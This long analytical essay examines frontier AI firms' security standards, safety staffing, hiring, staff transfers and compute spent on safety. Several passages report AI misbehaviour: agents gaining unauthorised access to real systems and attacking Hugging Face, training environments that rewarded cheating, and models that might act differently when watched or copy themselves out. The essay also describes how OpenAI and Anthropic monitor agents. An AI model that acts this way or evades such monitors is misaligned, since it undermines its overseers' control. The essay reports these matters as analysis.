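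Anthropic said it had implemented its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which should stop most attackers. The standard did not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, or employees who can request access to systems that process weights. Stein-Perlman notes that an outsider who hacks one of these employees could gain the same access. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop disloyal employees, so Anthropic's standard fell short of SL3 on this point even if the company met it completely.

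These thresholds depend on what a model can do, not on whether customers can use it. A model that automates AI research is most valuable inside the company, so a firm might keep it there for months. On a plain reading, such a model would need the promised protection even before release. But Stein-Perlman warns that a firm's model may reach a threshold before the firm has built the matching security, and Google DeepMind describes its levels only as recommendations.

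His main criticism was that even SL3 or SL4 would be very inadequate for powerful AI, since a firm that took time for safety could be overtaken by whoever stole its model. He accepted that firms did not need SL5 at the time, but he wanted them to work towards being able to switch it on, because he doubted they could affordably prepare for it in less than a couple of years. He also asked them to state what level they would choose without competitors, so that everyone could see how far competition had lowered their standards.

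In their policies, all three firms reserved the right to use weaker safeguards if others did not adopt comparable ones. Google DeepMind reasoned that its measures would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. That is true when a state can choose among several similar models, since it will steal the least protected one. It does not excuse a firm whose model is well ahead of the others, because the thief then has no substitute.

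The firms have also done some of the preparation that Stein-Perlman wanted. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer for contributing to the draft standard, but say this does not imply endorsement. They want a firm to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. Taking part in a working group costs far less than building the facilities, so it is weak evidence that a firm will pay for them.

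### What SL5 would cost

Nevo expects full-scale SL5 data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars. He proposes that the American government own them and run them with private partners, after testing the idea in small prototypes that run models but don't train them. Ladish guessed in 2024 that SL5 would take about a third of a company's total budget, though he admitted that he had no well-calibrated estimate. A third of Anthropic's 2025 operating expenses would have been about $4.2 billion. Like Brundage, Nevo doubts that firms will pay for this level of security on their own.

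Stronger protection also involves lead times that no amount of money can remove. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, still rely on a separate processor for some protections that Thiergart and colleagues want the AI chip itself to provide. Chipmakers take years to develop new security features, so a firm has to ask for them long before it needs them. It also has to build rooms that block stray electronic signals, and recruit and vet the people who will work there. The draft leaves open whether private vetting could ever be thorough enough.

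A firm could also lose flexibility in training. Thiergart and colleagues would keep the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated zones within a larger network that has no outside connection. Each enclave has to fit inside one facility, and large transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted physical storage devices. A firm may therefore be unable to train one model across several distant data centres, or may need a very different training method to do so.

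Given these drawbacks, Nevo proposes developing the tools now and deciding later whether to use them. He argues that having the option does not in itself slow AI progress. That is mostly right for hardware and buildings, but people also need practice working under the rules. A research team that had never worked under SL5 would discover in its first weeks that it needed dozens of tools and permissions nobody had planned for. If the firm switched to SL5 in an emergency, it would face strong pressure to grant exceptions, each of which could create a new weakness.

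### How security slows research

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the firm's newest model behaves differently when it detects that someone is monitoring it. On an ordinary system she can load the model, adjust its training, run a test and share the results the same afternoon. Under the draft SL5 standard she would have to work from a secured room, and her code would have to be tested and digitally signed before it could run in the enclave. If she then wanted to run a slightly different experiment, the new code would need approval too.

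Limits on outgoing data also delay research. They hinder theft because model weights are very large. In a hypothetical case where the weights take up 2 terabytes and the enclave lets out 1 gigabyte a day, a thief would need about five and a half years to copy them through that connection. But a safety researcher who wanted to take out 50 gigabytes of measurements from inside the model would have to wait 50 days, unless the firm let her analyse the data inside the enclave. RAND's experts disagreed fiercely over such limits. Some thought a firm could impose them with little harm to legitimate work, while others expected severe harm for little protection.

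Rules that protect weights may hinder safety research more than capability research. Much safety research consists of examining the most capable model available, trying different safety training on it, or looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors it. Thiergart and colleagues place interpretability research inside the enclaves because it needs direct access to the weights. Capability researchers can often test a new training method on a small model that needs less protection.

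Protecting research secrets puts more of the burden on capability work. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to the techniques and design knowledge behind better models. A firm cannot lock these insights in one place, as it can with weights, so it has to limit who knows what. Teams then see fewer of each other's results, have fewer colleagues to consult and sometimes repeat each other's work. Safety research also suffers if nobody tells safety researchers about a new training method whose risks they should be studying.

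The evidence that strong security slows research comes mostly from expert judgement and the design of the measures. It is convincing, but it doesn't establish how large the slowdown is. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures they expected to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture, and their estimates of the harm varied widely. Anthropic provides some indirect support. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a personal newsletter, the company warned in its October 2026 prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The warning appeared alongside a planned delay to protect weights from theft. Companies list many unlikely dangers in a prospectus, so the warning shows only that Anthropic took the possible slowdown seriously enough to disclose it.

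In Carlsmith's model of safe development, the effect of strict security on safety depends on how much it slows each kind of research. In the earlier example, the capability frontier advanced by 5 units a month and the safety range by 4, so the gap grew by 1. If strict security reduced these rates to 3 and 2, the gap would still grow by 1 a month, and the firm would be better protected from theft without the gap growing any faster. If it reduced them to 3 and 1, the gap would grow by 2 a month, twice as fast as before. Strict security could therefore slow a firm's capability work and still make the firm less safe.

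RAND recommends restricted interfaces, through which researchers can send a model questions and get answers without being able to copy the weights. These interfaces are better suited to studying a model's behaviour than its internal workings. Stronger security also helps safety directly, because many of the barriers that stop a thief from taking a model also stop a misaligned model from copying itself to the outside world. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a model as a kind of insider threat and expect the defences to overlap substantially, though their first draft includes no measures designed specifically for that threat.

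### Anthropic's measures in 2026

Anthropic adopted several of these defences during 2026. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August, described improvements to the systems that contain and monitor its models, and new practices for outside evaluators. On 30 November, Amodei described a broader programme to protect the company's weights and research secrets, and Anthropic also announced a training delay.

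The restricted computing clusters are the most important part. Mathur reports that Anthropic also plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect algorithmic secrets. That should make work harder for its capability researchers, who might be less affected if Anthropic protected only the model weights. The clusters resemble the isolated systems that RAND recommends at its higher levels, but "highly restricted" could describe anything from a short access list to a network with no outside connection. Nobody can place the clusters on RAND's scale without more detail.

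Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This number is hard to interpret because it combines serious flaws with trivial ones and doesn't show how many remain. A large total could mean that the company's systems were unusually weak or that it searched unusually well. Amodei said AI-driven searches were finding issues on a similar scale across the industry. If so, firms that have searched less thoroughly probably have thousands of similar flaws.

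The third measure is to replace outside software with versions that Anthropic writes with Claude's help. A frontier firm uses a great deal of outside code and has to trust the security of each supplier. RAND's SL5 list therefore limits software to what the firm develops internally or gets from an extremely reliable source. But RAND also warned that firms at SL1 are more likely to introduce new flaws than to fix old ones when they build their own security tools. A new internal program has had far fewer users to find its faults than widely used software has. Whether the replacements improve security therefore depends on how well Anthropic tests the new code, including the parts that Claude wrote.

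All of this is Anthropic's own account. Stein-Perlman observes that a firm cannot easily prove how secure it is, even if it wants to, so competitors will reasonably suspect each other of cutting corners. Publishing the full details would help attackers, so independent testing is more promising. Nevo proposes that American intelligence and military agencies test strategically important AI systems every three months, using the methods of the most capable states, and that firms be required to fix any critical weaknesses quickly.

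## How many people at the firms work on safety?

A Bloomberg Opinion column in March 2026 estimated that 373 people worked full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, which together had more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic accounted for 119 of the 373. The firms had declined to supply figures, so the columnist got the estimate from Glass.ai, a business intelligence company in London. The figures here are from Mint's republication of the column.

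### How Glass.ai counted

Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work. Its broad definition covered alignment, keeping AI tools secure, and preventing chatbots from sending users into psychosis, so the 373 people probably include some security staff.

Several choices raised the number. Glass.ai counted people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff" if they might work on safety, safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. These participants are usually outsiders, so they can add to the number of safety workers without being among the 11,000 employees.

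Other errors lowered the count. The search missed employees who had no public profile or whose profile gave no hint of safety work. Security staff may have good reasons to say little about their jobs online. A count of full-time safety workers also leaves out an engineer who spends two days a week on safeguards.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimate too low but again declined to give their own figures. OpenAI said it had large and growing safety teams, and Google DeepMind said an extensive team contributed to safety across the company. Anthropic said the figure of 119 "materially understates the number of people whose day job is reducing risks". xAI didn't reply.

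Anthropic also objected that safety was part of all its key teams' work. An episode from April 2026 supports this. Anthropic froze changes to its production reinforcement learning environments, the tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards, for about a month. It asked the employees responsible for them to test and repair the environments, because some rewarded cheating. A search for safety staff would probably miss most of those employees, although they spent part of that month on safety work.

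But a firm that says everyone works on safety can avoid giving any number. It could instead report how many full-time jobs its employees' safety work adds up to. The columnist took the lack of official figures as a sign that safety might not be the priority the firms claim. That is weak evidence, since the columnist also describes the firms as secretive about most of their work, including how they train their models.

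### What share of staff is that?

About 3.4% of employees work on safety, according to Glass.ai's figures. The table shows how this share changes if the true number of safety staff is two or three times higher, and if the total includes only technical staff. The source does not give the proportion of employees who are technical, so the last two columns assume it is a half or a third of the 11,000.

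| Safety staff | Share of all staff | Share of technical staff, if half are technical | Share of technical staff, if a third are technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 373 (Glass.ai) | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| 746 (twice as many) | 6.8% | 13.6% | 20.3% |
| 1,119 (three times as many) | 10.2% | 20.3% | 30.5% |

Safety workers are better counted as a share of technical staff than of all staff when judging how a firm divides its researchers, since a salesperson could not have done alignment research instead. But the highest figure in the table depends on two generous assumptions, that Glass.ai missed two out of three safety workers and that all safety workers are technical. Some probably are not, such as those who write the rules on what customers may do with a model. Even if Glass.ai did miss that many, about nine in ten of all employees do not work on safety.

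The share of Anthropic's staff who work on safety can only be estimated roughly. Its workforce grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, which draws on the company's registration statement. Steady growth would have given it between 3,200 and 4,100 employees in March 2026. The 119 safety staff would then be 3% to 4% of the company, about the same share as at the other three firms combined. That is surprising given Anthropic's reputation for safety, though Glass.ai may have undercounted its safety staff more than the other firms' if its safety work really is more spread out.

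A fast-growing firm can also hire many safety staff without raising their share of the workforce. Anthropic added about 4,360 people in those 21 months. It would have needed about 130 more safety staff to keep their share at 3%, or about 440 more to keep it at 10%.

A small team can still achieve a great deal. The columnist notes that about a dozen people, out of a workforce of about 4,000, did most of Google DeepMind's Nobel-winning work on protein folding, and that one person was the main author of the 84-page constitution that guides Claude's behaviour. The columnist meant these as examples of good works that bring a firm more attention than they cost. They also show why headcount is a poor measure of some kinds of research, though it is a better measure of work that grows with the business, such as investigating misuse among millions of users.

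### Safety in the firms' publications

Publications offer another way to estimate how much firms work on safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. Finke used a language model, Gemini-Flash-3, to estimate from the title alone how likely each item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded the safety estimate to yes or no and fitted a curve for each firm to show how the share of safety items changed over time.

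The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and clearly fell at Anthropic. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its output around 2023, and that someone judging only by recent publications might rank it level with OpenAI. He also suggested that Anthropic's share might have fallen only because the teams behind products such as Claude Code had begun to publish more.

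The samples are small. OpenAI's 59 posts come to about six a year, so reclassifying one post would change a typical year's share by about 17 percentage points. Finke notes that the firms' 90% confidence intervals overlap or nearly do, which makes any ranking doubtful. Another problem is that a paper that serves both safety and capability has to count entirely as one or the other.

A reader of Finke's cross-post on GreaterWrong pointed out a more serious flaw. Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not searched. If the company moved more of its safety writing there over the years, that move alone could explain the decline. Finke agreed that he would have to add the blog in a second version.

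Another reader objected that the firms publish little of their research on making frontier models more capable. Suppose a firm has 90 capability projects and 10 safety projects, and publishes eight of each. Half its publications would be about safety, but only a tenth of its projects. Finke had expected successful capability results to appear after about six months, but the reader replied that frontier firms rarely share them. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its language models, which lowers the share of its publications that are about safety, compared with the other two firms.

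Publication shares therefore show what a firm chooses to make public. They could help track one firm over time if its publication policy stayed the same, but a firm that started publishing less of its capability work would appear to care more about safety. One commenter dismissed the exercise because, in their view, none of the firms does safety work that could prevent a catastrophe. The evidence here falls well short of supporting that claim, but neither publications nor headcounts measure the quality of the work.

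### What the firms are hiring for

Job advertisements show where a firm wants to grow. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, Epoch AI, 2026) analysed the openings at leading firms in early March 2026. Over the previous year, sales and related roles had risen from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

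Their analysis gives no separate share for safety or security. If its research category covers safety research, the figures of 12% and 7% are upper limits on the share of openings for safety researchers, but security engineers and people who investigate misuse probably belong to other categories. Epoch AI also keeps a daily archive of both firms' postings, last updated on 25 November 2026. Readers could use it to track safety and security openings over time, though they would have to decide how to classify titles such as "research engineer".

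*What frontier AI labs are actually building*, an anonymous tracker, listed 58 openings in trust and safety and 195 in sales at OpenAI in May 2026. It puts sales at 29% of OpenAI's openings, which implies that trust and safety made up about 9%. That is well above the 3.4% in the Glass.ai estimate, but the two categories may cover different jobs. The tracker describes the trust and safety jobs as a requirement for government contracts and "not mission", a claim about motives that a count of openings cannot support.

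In July 2026 Anthropic was hiring 32 safety and security specialists to stop people using its models for purposes such as nuclear weapons development, cybercrime and financial fraud, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026). Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) put the pay for such roles in the middle to upper $200,000s. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company regularly hired experts in sensitive fields to test its systems and strengthen its defences before releasing a model.

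The 32 jobs would add about a quarter to Glass.ai's figure for Anthropic, but they equal only 0.6% of its workforce that September. Their advertised pay totals $8 million to $9 million a year, excluding share awards and other costs. Going by Epoch AI's estimate, Anthropic spent about that much on compute every two hours in the third quarter of 2026. Cost can hardly be the main reason a frontier firm has few specialists of this kind.

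Lindsay's *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* treats job postings as a sign of a firm's priorities, but they also reflect which jobs are hard to fill. A firm with a large and stable safety team may advertise few safety jobs, and one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none, as Denain and Hutcheson warn. Postings also leave out employees who move to safety from other teams, as many did in 2026.

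### Staff transfers in 2026

Anthropic began its first large transfer of staff in early April. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers from pretraining and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security. It also paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

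Most of the transfer was over by the time of that summer's incidents, in which AI agents gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, though Anthropic disclosed it only on 31 August. The company says it acted in April because its exposure was growing faster than its defences, as its Mythos model had become a likely target for well-resourced attackers and employees were using far more autonomous agents than its existing controls could handle.

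The 150 engineers outnumber all the safety staff that Glass.ai had found at Anthropic a month earlier, which shows how quickly a firm can change the numbers. The estimate may still have been right, because these engineers had other jobs in March and some of them moved to reliability or privacy work. The spring effort included reducing the number of accounts with access to model weights or customer data, blocking outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default and retiring old infrastructure. A capable product engineer can do much of that without special training, while a newcomer to alignment research might need months to become useful.

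When Anthropic announced the delay to its next model in November, it also announced a second transfer of staff to safety and security work. According to Mathur, more than 100 employees, including some senior technical team leaders, were to join the dozens of technical staff who had already moved. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* describes the new group as technical employees too. The group is about 2% of Anthropic's September workforce and a considerably larger share of its technical staff.

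Adding these figures could count some people twice. The dozens who had moved before November may include researchers from the spring effort, and many of the 150 product engineers had probably gone back to their old teams. Neither report of the November transfer says how long it will last. The transfers are still better evidence of effort than the job advertisements, because Anthropic gave up other work to move these people. But all the numbers come from the company.

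OpenAI reportedly made a larger shift in relative terms. According to a second-hand account, its president, Greg Brockman, told people that a quarter of its production engineers had moved to security. That share can't be converted into a headcount without knowing how many production engineers OpenAI has and whom it counts as one.

Such a move would fit Brockman's argument in *The Defender's Window* that AI is making old security weaknesses easier to find and exploit, and that companies have to fix them now. He also acknowledges that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had first broken into OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The break-in gives OpenAI a strong practical reason to reinforce security, but it does not confirm the figure of a quarter.

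### Departures and dissolved teams

Some staff moved into safety work while others left it. OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, as Lindsay notes, a few months after disbanding its better-known Superalignment team. Members of a disbanded team may continue their safety work in other teams, so the number of people doing such work does not necessarily fall. But they lose a manager who can argue for staff and compute for them, and it becomes harder for outsiders to see whether the work continues.

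Several people who left in 2026 criticised their former employers. Mint reports that Mrinank Sharma, who headed Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, quit in February and described constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" in his farewell note. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist who left OpenAI, warned that the company was optimising its models for engagement over users' welfare, as Facebook had done. In September NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, another Anthropic researcher, had quit before his equity vested and had warned that AI could kill all humans.

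These people knew the firms from inside, and Coxon apparently gave up money to leave, which makes it more credible that their concerns are sincere. However, people who leave and speak publicly are more likely to be unhappy than colleagues who stay or who leave quietly for a better offer. If a tenth of the 373 safety workers changed jobs in a year, about 37 would leave even if none had a complaint. A handful of public resignations therefore cannot show how common the complaints are.

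The critics also warn of different things. Hitzig's warning concerns a particular choice, which outsiders could partly check by studying how OpenAI's products change. The passage from Sharma's note describes pressure without naming a decision that went wrong. Coxon's warning is about the danger of the technology, and someone could share it while thinking that Anthropic was more careful than its rivals. The columnist also reports that former staff had rarely seen safety concerns hold back a model. That testimony predates June 2026, when Anthropic ended a months-long delay in the general release of its Mythos models.

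Employees who stay are also biased. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic's outstanding stock options on 30 June 2026 were worth about $98 billion more than it would cost to exercise them, and about $48 billion of that came from options that holders could not yet exercise. Employees with such options have a strong financial reason to stay and to avoid damaging the company in public, so their silence is poor evidence that they are satisfied.

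### When AI agents do part of the work

Headcounts became less informative during 2026 as AI took over more of the work. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, according to Rai's account of the company's amended share-offering documents, *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The company also uses Claude to run experiments, generate training data and automate evaluations and safety audits. Ten people working on either safety or capability could therefore do work that once required a much larger team.

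The balance between safety and capability work depends partly on how much each team can use the models. Anthropic valued its internal use of Claude at the prices it charges customers, and in April 2026 that value exceeded its monthly personnel costs, excluding share awards, for the first time. That value grew more than 250-fold between January and September. If a firm has 10 safety researchers and 90 capability researchers, and each capability researcher uses twice as many agents as each safety researcher, then safety has 10% of the researchers but only about 5% of the agents.

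## How much compute and money goes to safety?

Safety teams need compute to run experiments and AI agents, but frontier firms have published few figures on how much these teams get. The best-known figure comes from a promise OpenAI made in 2023.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI founded the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, led the team with Jan Leike, who had headed the company's alignment research. OpenAI aimed to solve the problem within four years and promised the team 20% of the compute the company had already secured (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023).

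The words "to date" limited the promise to compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, though some readers assumed at the time that the company meant a fifth of everything it would have over the next four years. The announcement also said OpenAI would dedicate the compute "over the next four years" to solving superintelligence alignment. OpenAI called the new Superalignment team its chief research bet but expected many other teams to contribute, so the compute was not for that team alone.

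Leike said that "20% of compute is not a small amount" (AIwire, *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI*, 2023). That was fair in 2023, but the same quantity becomes a small share of the total if a company's compute grows fast. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) also cites a source familiar with the team, who said nobody had explained whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year.

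The table shows how much these readings differ. It assumes that the compute secured by July 2023 could supply 100 units a year, and that OpenAI's total supply then tripled every year. Both numbers are invented. The percentages are shares of each year's total supply.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 (100 units) | Year 2 (300) | Year 3 (900) | Year 4 (2,700) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
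| 5 units every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Even on the most generous reading, OpenAI could have kept its promise in the fourth year with less than 1% of its compute.

### What the Superalignment team received

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. About half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn it never received anything close to 20% of the compute secured by July 2023. It got a much smaller amount from the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

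The team still published research, including experiments from December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. One source said the shortage of compute had prevented the team's more ambitious projects.

Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever left, and wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman replied that they were grateful to him and that safety work had to keep increasing to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted to emphasise testing models under development over theoretical work on future ones. In the passages Kahn quotes, they did not defend the team's allocation or mention the 20%. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

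Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company, and some may have had grievances. But they agreed on the main point, and Leike had confirmed part of it under his own name. They could not say what share of the July 2023 compute the team received, and their account is consistent with either 2% or 10%.

The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, which left the team without the only member influential enough to argue for its compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. Both accounts suggest that the team's compute depended on its standing within the company and hardly at all on the public promise.

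It is harder to establish whether OpenAI broke its promise. The four years run until July 2027, and compute used by other alignment teams would count too. Outsiders could check this only if OpenAI published how much compute it had secured in July 2023 and how much of that had since gone to superintelligence alignment. Still, if OpenAI seriously intended to deliver the compute later, it had little reason to refuse small requests in the first year and then dissolve the team it had called its chief bet.

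### The cost of monitoring at OpenAI

After its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI expanded the system that monitors its models during training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored.

The system first uses small detectors to inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the short piece of text that the model produces at each step. The detectors pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs of problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they do not, they are expected to pause the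 activity.

OpenAI requires safety monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools, such as programs that run code. In August it extended the requirement to all tool use by Astra, a then-unreleased model that it suspected had critical hacking abilities. Reinforcement learning involves a great deal of inference, because the model has to attempt each task before it can receive a reward. But the roughly 20% compute overhead does not apply to pretraining or to the many customer conversations that the monitoring system doesn't cover. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the company says it will not charge customers for the extra compute.

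A 20% overhead is also less than 20% of the total. If a firm monitors 100 units of work, monitoring adds 20 units and so makes up 20 of the 120, or one sixth. If the firm monitors only part of its work, the share is smaller still.

| Share of the firm's other compute that it monitors | Monitoring, per 100 units of other compute | Monitoring as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 20 | 16.7% |
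| Half | 10 | 9.1% |
| A quarter | 5 | 4.8% |
| A tenth | 2 | 2.0% |

OpenAI has not said which row is closest to its own position, and it warns that the overhead varies substantially between kinds of work. At the same time, the company was rebuilding its research environments to isolate risky work from the internet, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The 20% for monitoring includes neither this rebuilding nor any alignment research.

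### Compute moved from training to safety

In September 2026 Mark Chen, who helps lead OpenAI's research, reportedly told *MIT Technology Review* that the company had moved 5% to 10% of compute from training new models to safety. That figure excludes any compute already used for safety, so the total share could be well above 10%.

The size of the transfer also depends on whether the percentage applies to all compute or only to training compute. If OpenAI had 1,000 units of compute and used 400 for training, moving 5% to 10% of the total would give safety 50 to 100 more units, while moving the same share of training compute would give it 20 to 40.

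Chen's 5% to 10% and the 20% monitoring overhead can't be added to show that 25% to 30% of OpenAI's compute goes to safety. Chen's figure is a share of total compute, while the overhead is a share of monitored inference, and some of the compute that moved to safety is probably used for monitoring. If 200 of the 1,000 units were monitored inference, monitoring would take 40 more. All 40 could come from the 50 to 100 units that had moved, and safety would still have gained only 5% to 10% of the total.

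If Chen meant all of OpenAI's compute, the company moved far more to safety in 2026 than its 2023 promise required by then. Even if its supply had only doubled each year after July 2023, a fifth of the July 2023 amount would be 2.5% of the supply in the fourth year. But the compute came three years after the promise, following a serious incident, and much of it may go to monitoring current models, whereas the Superalignment team was supposed to prepare for much smarter ones.

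### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic's safety share of about 6% is easier to interpret because it has a stated total, the compute the company used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026. The figure is also conservative because Anthropic has a strict rule for counting mixed work.

Press reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Soni and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes it as safety's share of the research that AI itself carried out. That would mean AI-run research devoted twice as large a share to safety as research overall did. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as AI-run research's share of all research compute, which would not measure safety work at all. The 6% figure is safer to use because all three reports agree on it.

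One week is a small sample. A large training run that week would lower the safety share, and a big round of safety tests would raise it. The week also came before Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 employees to safety and security in November. Anthropic plans to publish such measurements regularly. It also intends to have outside evaluators monitor them, which would make later figures more credible.

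The 6% may also leave out some of the work that OpenAI's 20% includes. According to Mint, an automated monitor checks every action by Anthropic's internal agents before it takes effect. The monitor checked more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a human. If Anthropic treats this monitoring as part of the cost of running agents, the 6% does not include it. Comparing the two companies' percentages therefore does not show which does more for safety.

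### What Anthropic's prospectus shows

Anthropic's prospectus, filed publicly on 26 October 2026, made it possible to estimate the cost of that share. The table uses figures from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The outlet calculated the last row, a minimum estimate, by subtracting the cost of serving customers and of free access to Claude from the total.

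| | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | 14 times |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8 times |
| Serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3 times |
| Training, research and internal use | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9 times |

The prospectus doesn't list safety spending separately, and neither do the estimates of the company's 2025 spending. Safeguards that check customers' requests may even be counted under the cost of serving customers. According to The Indian Express, the earlier draft didn't disclose spending on safety research either, and it described the returns on safety investments as unclear. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic treats compute as one shared resource and doesn't reveal how much goes to training, research and customers.

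Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* reports that compute and infrastructure expenses for January to September rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, from a year earlier. That implies a total of about $18.8 billion, including about $9.8 billion in the third quarter. If two thirds of the third-quarter amount still went on training, research and internal use, 6% of that part would be about $390 million, or $30 million a week. This rough estimate assumes that the July week was typical and that the 6% applies to the whole category, including internal uses other than research. It excludes salaries and security.

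Thirty million dollars a week is a lot of money for safety research, but Anthropic's other research compute is growing by much larger amounts. Nobody has published the safety share for 2025. If it was also 6%, safety compute grew from about $70 million in the first half of 2025 to about $360 million a year later, while all other training, research and internal use grew from $1.1 billion to $5.6 billion. These figures would support both a claim by Anthropic that it had increased safety compute fivefold and a critic's claim that the gap between safety and other compute had widened by more than $4 billion.

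A shortage of chips, rather than of money, limits safety compute at Anthropic, since customers want more compute than the company can supply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. The Indian Express reports in *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* that compute costs also fell from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% a year later.

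That shortage means safety compute costs a firm more than its price. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned nearly $7 in revenue for every dollar it spent on serving customers. If it moved $100 million of compute from customers to safety, it could lose up to about $680 million in sales. The real loss would probably be smaller, because a firm would turn away its least profitable customers first. Taking the compute from capability research instead wouldn't reduce immediate sales, but it might make the next model weaker.

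Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because the company wants to look as normal as possible to investors. If he is right, the lack of a line for safety spending is poor evidence that the spending is small, since a company trying to reassure investors might not want to draw attention to a large amount.

### The proposal of one third

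In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to devote a much higher share of their AI research and development budgets, at least a third, to safety and ethical use. The figure is based on a judgement that safety and other AI research deserve effort on a similar scale, not on a calculation of costs and benefits.

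A firm that devotes 6% of its budget to safety can raise that share to a third in two ways. It can keep its budget at 100 units and raise safety from 6 to 33, cutting everything else by 29%, from 94 to 67. Or it can keep everything else at 94 and raise safety to 47, which increases the budget to 141.

Growth on that scale is not unusual. Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use grew by a factor of 4.9 in a year. At that rate, total compute grows by 41% in about two and a half months. If Anthropic had given safety all its additional research compute for that long, safety's share would have reached a third without any cut to capability compute. Capability compute would not have grown during those months, and afterwards it could have grown only as fast as safety compute if safety was to keep its third.

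Safety researchers might not be able to use that much more compute so quickly. An increase from 6 to 47 units is nearly eightfold, and Anthropic says that safety research usually needs less compute than training very large models. A third of the money may therefore be a more sensible goal than a third of the compute. It could pay for more researchers, outside research, and security, if the firm counts that as safety.

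Buying more compute for safety will get harder if frontier firms come to use most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the top developers together probably used less than half. They could therefore grow faster than chip production by taking a larger share of the supply. If they take much more of it within a few years, as they may, their growth would then depend more directly on chip production. Extra compute for safety would more often have to come from capability work or service to customers.

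### How much should society spend?

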